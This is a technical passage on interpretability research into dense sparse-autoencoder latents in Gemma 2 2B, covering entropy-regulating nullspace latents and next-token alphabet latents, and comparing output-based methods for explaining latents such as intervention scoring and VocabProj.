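After its last layer, a language model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which produces one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Some directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on the logits, and together they form a near-nullspace of the matrix. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that this subspace still accounts for a substantial part of the length of each activation. An SAE has to reconstruct that part too, so they expected to find dense latents there. Stolfo and colleagues had already reported in a workshop paper that dense latents reconstruct a subspace of the unembedding matrix.

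Sun and colleagues ranked directions by their effect on the logits and took the ten weakest. For each latent at layer 25, they then measured how much of its encoder direction lies in the span of those ten. If the ten directions are the columns of $\mathbf{U}$, this fraction is

$$\alpha_{10} = \frac{\|\mathbf{U}^{\top}\mathbf{e}_i\|}{\|\mathbf{e}_i\|}$$

A latent counts as nullspace-aligned if $\alpha_{10}$ exceeds 0.2. Only about 0.4% of the SAE's latents qualify, but 75% of those are dense. These make up 40% of the layer's dense latents, or about 42 of 105.

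The cut-off is fairly loose, since a latent with $\alpha_{10}=0.2$ has only 4% of its squared length in the near-nullspace. The alignment is still unlikely to be chance, because a random direction in the 2,304-dimensional residual stream would have a value of about 0.07.

A direction that barely affects the logits can nevertheless change how confident the model is. Before unembedding, the model rescales the residual stream by dividing it by its root mean square, a step called RMSNorm. Split the activation into a part $\mathbf{s}$ that affects the logits and a part $\mathbf{n}$, at right angles to it, that doesn't. With $n_d$ dimensions and an unembedding matrix $W$, and leaving out the learned weights of the normalisation, the logits are

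$$\boldsymbol{\ell} = \frac{\sqrt{n_d}\;W\mathbf{s}}{\sqrt{\|\mathbf{s}\|^2+\|\mathbf{n}\|^2}}$$

A longer $\mathbf{n}$ shrinks all the logits by the same factor. Suppose only two next tokens are possible and their logits are 4 and 0. The first has a probability of 98%, and the entropy of the prediction, a measure of the model's uncertainty, is 0.13 bits. If the length of $\mathbf{n}$ grows from zero to that of $\mathbf{s}$, the logits become 2.8 and 0. The first token is still more likely, but its probability falls to 94% and the entropy rises to 0.31 bits.

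*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), by Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, had linked this mechanism to individual neurons. To test whether the mechanism also involves dense latents, Sun and colleagues took the latents with $\alpha_{10}$ above 0.3, keeping one from each antipodal pair. For each latent, they replaced the activation's component along the decoder direction with a constant and measured the change in entropy over 10,000 tokens. Some of these latents changed the entropy far more than 50 randomly chosen latents did, and latent 14325 had by far the largest effect.

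Removing the direction of latent 14325 and its opposite, 13748, lowered the entropy, which fits the formula because a shorter $\mathbf{n}$ makes the logits larger. When Sun and colleagues repeated the ablation with the rescaling factor frozen at its original value, the effect was much smaller. This also fits, since $\mathbf{n}$ has no influence on the logits when the denominator is fixed. The combined activation of the two latents also correlates strongly with the entropy of the model's output.

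The 50 random latents are a weak comparison, however, because on average fewer than one of them would be dense. Removing any direction along which activations are large shortens the activation and therefore enlarges the remaining logits. Some of the difference may come from how large the activations are along the removed direction and have little to do with the near-nullspace. Dense latents outside the near-nullspace, matched for variance, would be a better control. They should keep more of their effect when the rescaling factor is frozen, because they also act on the logits directly.

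Not every latent in this class regulates entropy. Some had a negligible effect when removed. Sun and colleagues speculate that these latents track other signals, such as the one behind the attention sink, in which many tokens attend heavily to the start of the text. The class is defined by geometry, so belonging to it doesn't show what a latent does.

One could explain the pair 14325 and 13748 in a single line, as tracking Gemma 2 2B's uncertainty about the next token. But an explainer would have trouble finding this explanation, since moments of uncertainty have no word or topic in common. Sun and colleagues likewise found nullspace-aligned latents hard to interpret from the tokens on which they fire. Even with the right explanation, a scorer would still need to estimate another model's uncertainty. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, may assign a high probability to a name that Gemma 2 2B fails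 to predict.

### Latents for the first letter of the next token

Other latents at layer 25 act on the logits directly. Multiplying the unembedding matrix by a latent's decoder direction shows how much the latent raises or lowers each token's logit. Sun and colleagues listed the 100 tokens that each latent raises most and the 100 it lowers most. They called a latent an alphabet latent if at least 90 tokens in either list began with the same character. Of the 114 alphabet latents they found, 21 (18%) are dense, compared with about 0.6% of all latents in the SAE. These 21 make up a fifth of the layer's dense latents.

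| Latent | Initial letter(s) | Density | Share of the 100 tokens with that first letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | T | 16% | 99% |
| 15287 | R | 16% | 98% |
| 2651 | U | 11% | 93% |
| 12114 | S, often SL | 0.6% | 95% |
| 357 | B, often BR | 0.6% | 91% |

Alphabet latents relate to the opening letters of the next token, whereas earlier research had found latents for the first letter of the current token. Dense alphabet latents affect many short tokens that share only a first letter, while sparser ones tend to affect tokens that share a longer beginning, such as "br" or "sl". Alphabet latents become dense only in the model's last layer.

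An explanation that describes only the input can be badly wrong for such a latent. Latent 2651 fires on 11% of tokens, but only about 1% of words in ordinary English text begin with U, so the explanation "fires when the next word begins with U" would be wrong for most of its firings. The latent may respond to a small chance that such a word comes next, or it may fire to make such words less likely. Either way, the letter describes the latent's effect on the output far better than it describes the text on which the latent fires.

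An explainer that reads windows of text is unlikely to identify the letter U, because the marked tokens come before a possible word starting with U, and in most cases no such word follows. The marked contexts would be a loose mixture, so the explanation would probably be vague.

### Scoring an explanation by the latent's effect

Paulo and colleagues proposed intervention scoring for latents whose effect on the output is easier to state than the text that activates them. The explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, sees a few prompts along with the tokens whose probability rose most when the researchers strengthened the latent. From these it writes a short description of what the latent promotes. The subject model then continues other prompts twice, with and without the intervention, and a scorer reads the continuations. Let $\mathbf{z}$ be the explanation, $\mathbf{y}$ a continuation without the intervention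 and $\mathbf{y}'$ one with it. The score is

$$S=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(\mathbf{z}\mid\mathbf{y}')}{p(\mathbf{z}\mid\mathbf{y})}\right]$$

where $p$ is the probability that the scorer gives the explanation after reading a continuation, and the average runs over prompts and continuations. A score of 2 means that, on a geometric average, the scorer finds the explanation about 7.4 times as probable after reading the altered text.

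A strong enough intervention would make any latent look interpretable, because the model would produce the same few tokens whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength for each latent until the intervention shifted the model's next-token distribution by a fixed KL divergence. Latents from a trained SAE then scored higher than latents from a random SAE, and higher than the same latents with shuffled explanations. Scores were higher in layers closer to the output.

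In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so latents with poor text-based explanations were on average a little easier to explain by their effects. Each latent had a separate explanation for each test. The correlation is weak in early layers because nearly all intervention scores there are low. It is also weak in the last layer, 41, for reasons that Paulo and colleagues couldn't identify.

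Paulo and colleagues did not report results by density, so nobody can tell from this experiment whether dense latents contribute to the negative correlation. The procedure might also suit some dense latents poorly, because it cuts each 64-token prompt off at the first token on which the latent fires. If a latent fires once, at a random place in the prompt, about 32 tokens remain on average. A latent that fires independently on 30% of tokens first fires after about three tokens, which leaves the model almost no context to continue from. This is not a fair test of topic latents, because their meaning may depend on a long passage.

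Alphabet latents should do much better, because "words beginning with R" is easy to recognise in a list of promoted tokens and fairly easy in a continuation. Entropy latents probably wouldn't, because each continuation has at most eight new tokens, which is hardly enough for a scorer to tell that the model had become less certain.

### Explanations based on output tokens

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tests two less compute-intensive ways to explain a latent by its output. VocabProj multiplies the latent's direction by the unembedding matrix, much as in the search for alphabet latents, and gives the explainer the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. TokenChange runs the model on 32 random prompts with the latent held at a high value, and gives the explainer the tokens whose logits changed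 most. The paper compares both with the standard method, MaxAct, which uses the text that activates the latent most strongly.

The researchers then tested each explanation in two ways. In the output test, they amplified the latent while the model wrote text, then did the same with two other latents chosen at random. A judge had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the explanation, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The explanation passed if the latent's peak activation per sentence was higher on average in the first group.

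MaxAct generally did better on the input test, while VocabProj and TokenChange did better on the output test, sometimes by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three usually did best on both tests. For residual-stream latents in Gemma 2, combining the two output-based methods came within 3.5 points of MaxAct even on the input test.

A latent's inputs and outputs can also complement each other. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a latent that fires on competitive business text and promotes words about war. Together these suggest "trade war" or "bidding war", which neither shows alone. Among 100 latents whose explanations passed both tests, they judged the input-based (MaxAct) and output-based (VocabProj) explanations to be similar for 41%. For another 23%, the two combined into a fuller meaning, and for 23% the output-based explanation was more general. The remaining 13% had no clear relation.

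Gur-Arieh and colleagues also did not treat dense latents as a separate group in their main results. They sampled 4,160 latents at random from the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. If 0.6% of these were dense, as at layer 25, the sample contained about 27 dense latents, too few to influence the averages.

Anyone who repeats the comparison for dense latents should also correct the input test for density, because the test favours dense latents, whereas detection with short windows works against them. Suppose the explanation is completely wrong and each sentence has 20 tokens. A latent at 0.1% density will usually not fire in any of the ten sentences, so both means are zero and the explanation fails. It passes by luck only about 9% of the time. A latent at 30% density fires in nearly every sentence, so the two means almost always differ, and the wrong explanation passes half the time.

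VocabProj seems well suited to alphabet latents, particularly as it works best in late layers. It is a poor match for entropy latents. Sun and colleagues found that nullspace-aligned latents mostly promote tokens that the model hardly learned during training, so a list of these tokens would mislead the explainer. TokenChange includes the effect of rescaling, but it also reports that effect as a list of tokens. Adding the change in entropy to the explainer's input would be a simple remedy. Gur-Arieh and colleagues themselves expect difficulty with anything that vocabulary tokens can't naturally express, such as position.

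In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner report that features' connections to later parts of the model predict which features will steer its behaviour. This idea is easy to apply to dense latents in layer 25, because only the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix come after that layer. Entropy latents act mainly through the normalisation, and alphabet latents act mainly through the unembedding matrix.

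### The first principal component

The antipodal pairs of latents that reconstruct most of the first principal component have no known function, and Sun and colleagues could not readily interpret them. They compared layer 12 SAEs with different dictionary sizes and L0 values. Every SAE had latents aligned with this component, and the number of these latents did not rise much.

A direction can account for a lot of variance without representing a single quantity. Suppose the model stores two quantities of equal variance on perpendicular axes, and the quantities have a correlation of 0.2. The first principal component of the plane then lies exactly halfway between the axes, as it would for any positive correlation. A latent along this component has a correlation of 0.77 with each quantity. Someone looking for either quantity would find partial evidence for it, but no single label would fit the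 latent.

Sun and colleagues also found a group of very dense latents that align with the SAE's constant vector, $\mathbf{c}$, which is usually close to the average activation. These latents may therefore adjust how much of the average the reconstruction contains on each token, but this guess is based only on their direction.

### How many dense latents remain unexplained

Sun and colleagues count fewer than half of the dense latents as explained, but that share depends on the cut-offs they chose for their automatic tests. They call the cut-offs reasonable choices for illustration and do not expect the tests to be perfect.

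| Class | Cut-off | A latent exactly at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation of 0.4 | Distance explains 16% of the variation in ranks |
| Topic | 75% of flips correct | One flip in four goes the wrong way |
| Near-nullspace | $\alpha_{10}$ of 0.2 | 4% of the squared length is in the near-nullspace |
| Alphabet | 90 of 100 tokens | Ten tokens begin with something else |
| Meaningful word | AUC of 0.75 | Balanced accuracy of 75% |
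| First principal component | Cosine similarity of 0.75 | 44% of the squared length lies in other directions |

The alphabet test is strict, but a latent can pass the near-nullspace test even if most of its direction lies outside that subspace. Stricter limits in the position and near-nullspace tests would leave more latents unexplained. The overview gives a latent only one label even if it passes two tests, and word class and principal component have the lowest priority. Those two classes therefore look smaller than they are, but the unexplained share is unaffected.

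The number of explained dense latents also depends on the density threshold. All seven dense alphabet latents that Sun and colleagues list have densities between 11% and 16%, so none of them would count as dense with a threshold of 20%.

At layer 25, the near-nullspace and alphabet classes together cover about 63 of the 105 dense latents, or 60%, if they don't overlap. If "explained" means that someone has shown what a latent does, the share drops to 22%, made up of the 21 alphabet latents and the pair with the clearest effect on entropy. The true share for these two classes is probably between 22% and 60%, because other nullspace-aligned latents also changed the entropy.

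Anthropic's six out of ten isn't comparable with Sun and colleagues' "fewer than half". Chen and Batson looked at examples of the ten densest latents in a transcoder and accepted any plausible interpretation. Sun and colleagues applied fixed tests to SAE latents in every layer of a different model.

Some of the remaining latents may make sense only as part of a group. Chen and Batson suggest that their four unexplained latents might span part of a more interpretable subspace, citing the random-seed results in *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. If so, an explainer would have to describe several latents together.

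Others may be noisy sums of sparse features, as Sun and colleagues suspect. One could look for these by predicting a dense latent's projection from the sparse latents active on the same token. The prediction should be accurate for a sum of sparse features and less accurate for a signal with its own source, such as position. High accuracy wouldn't prove that a latent is noise, though. A word largely determines its class, so sparse latents for particular words would also predict much of a content-word latent's activity.
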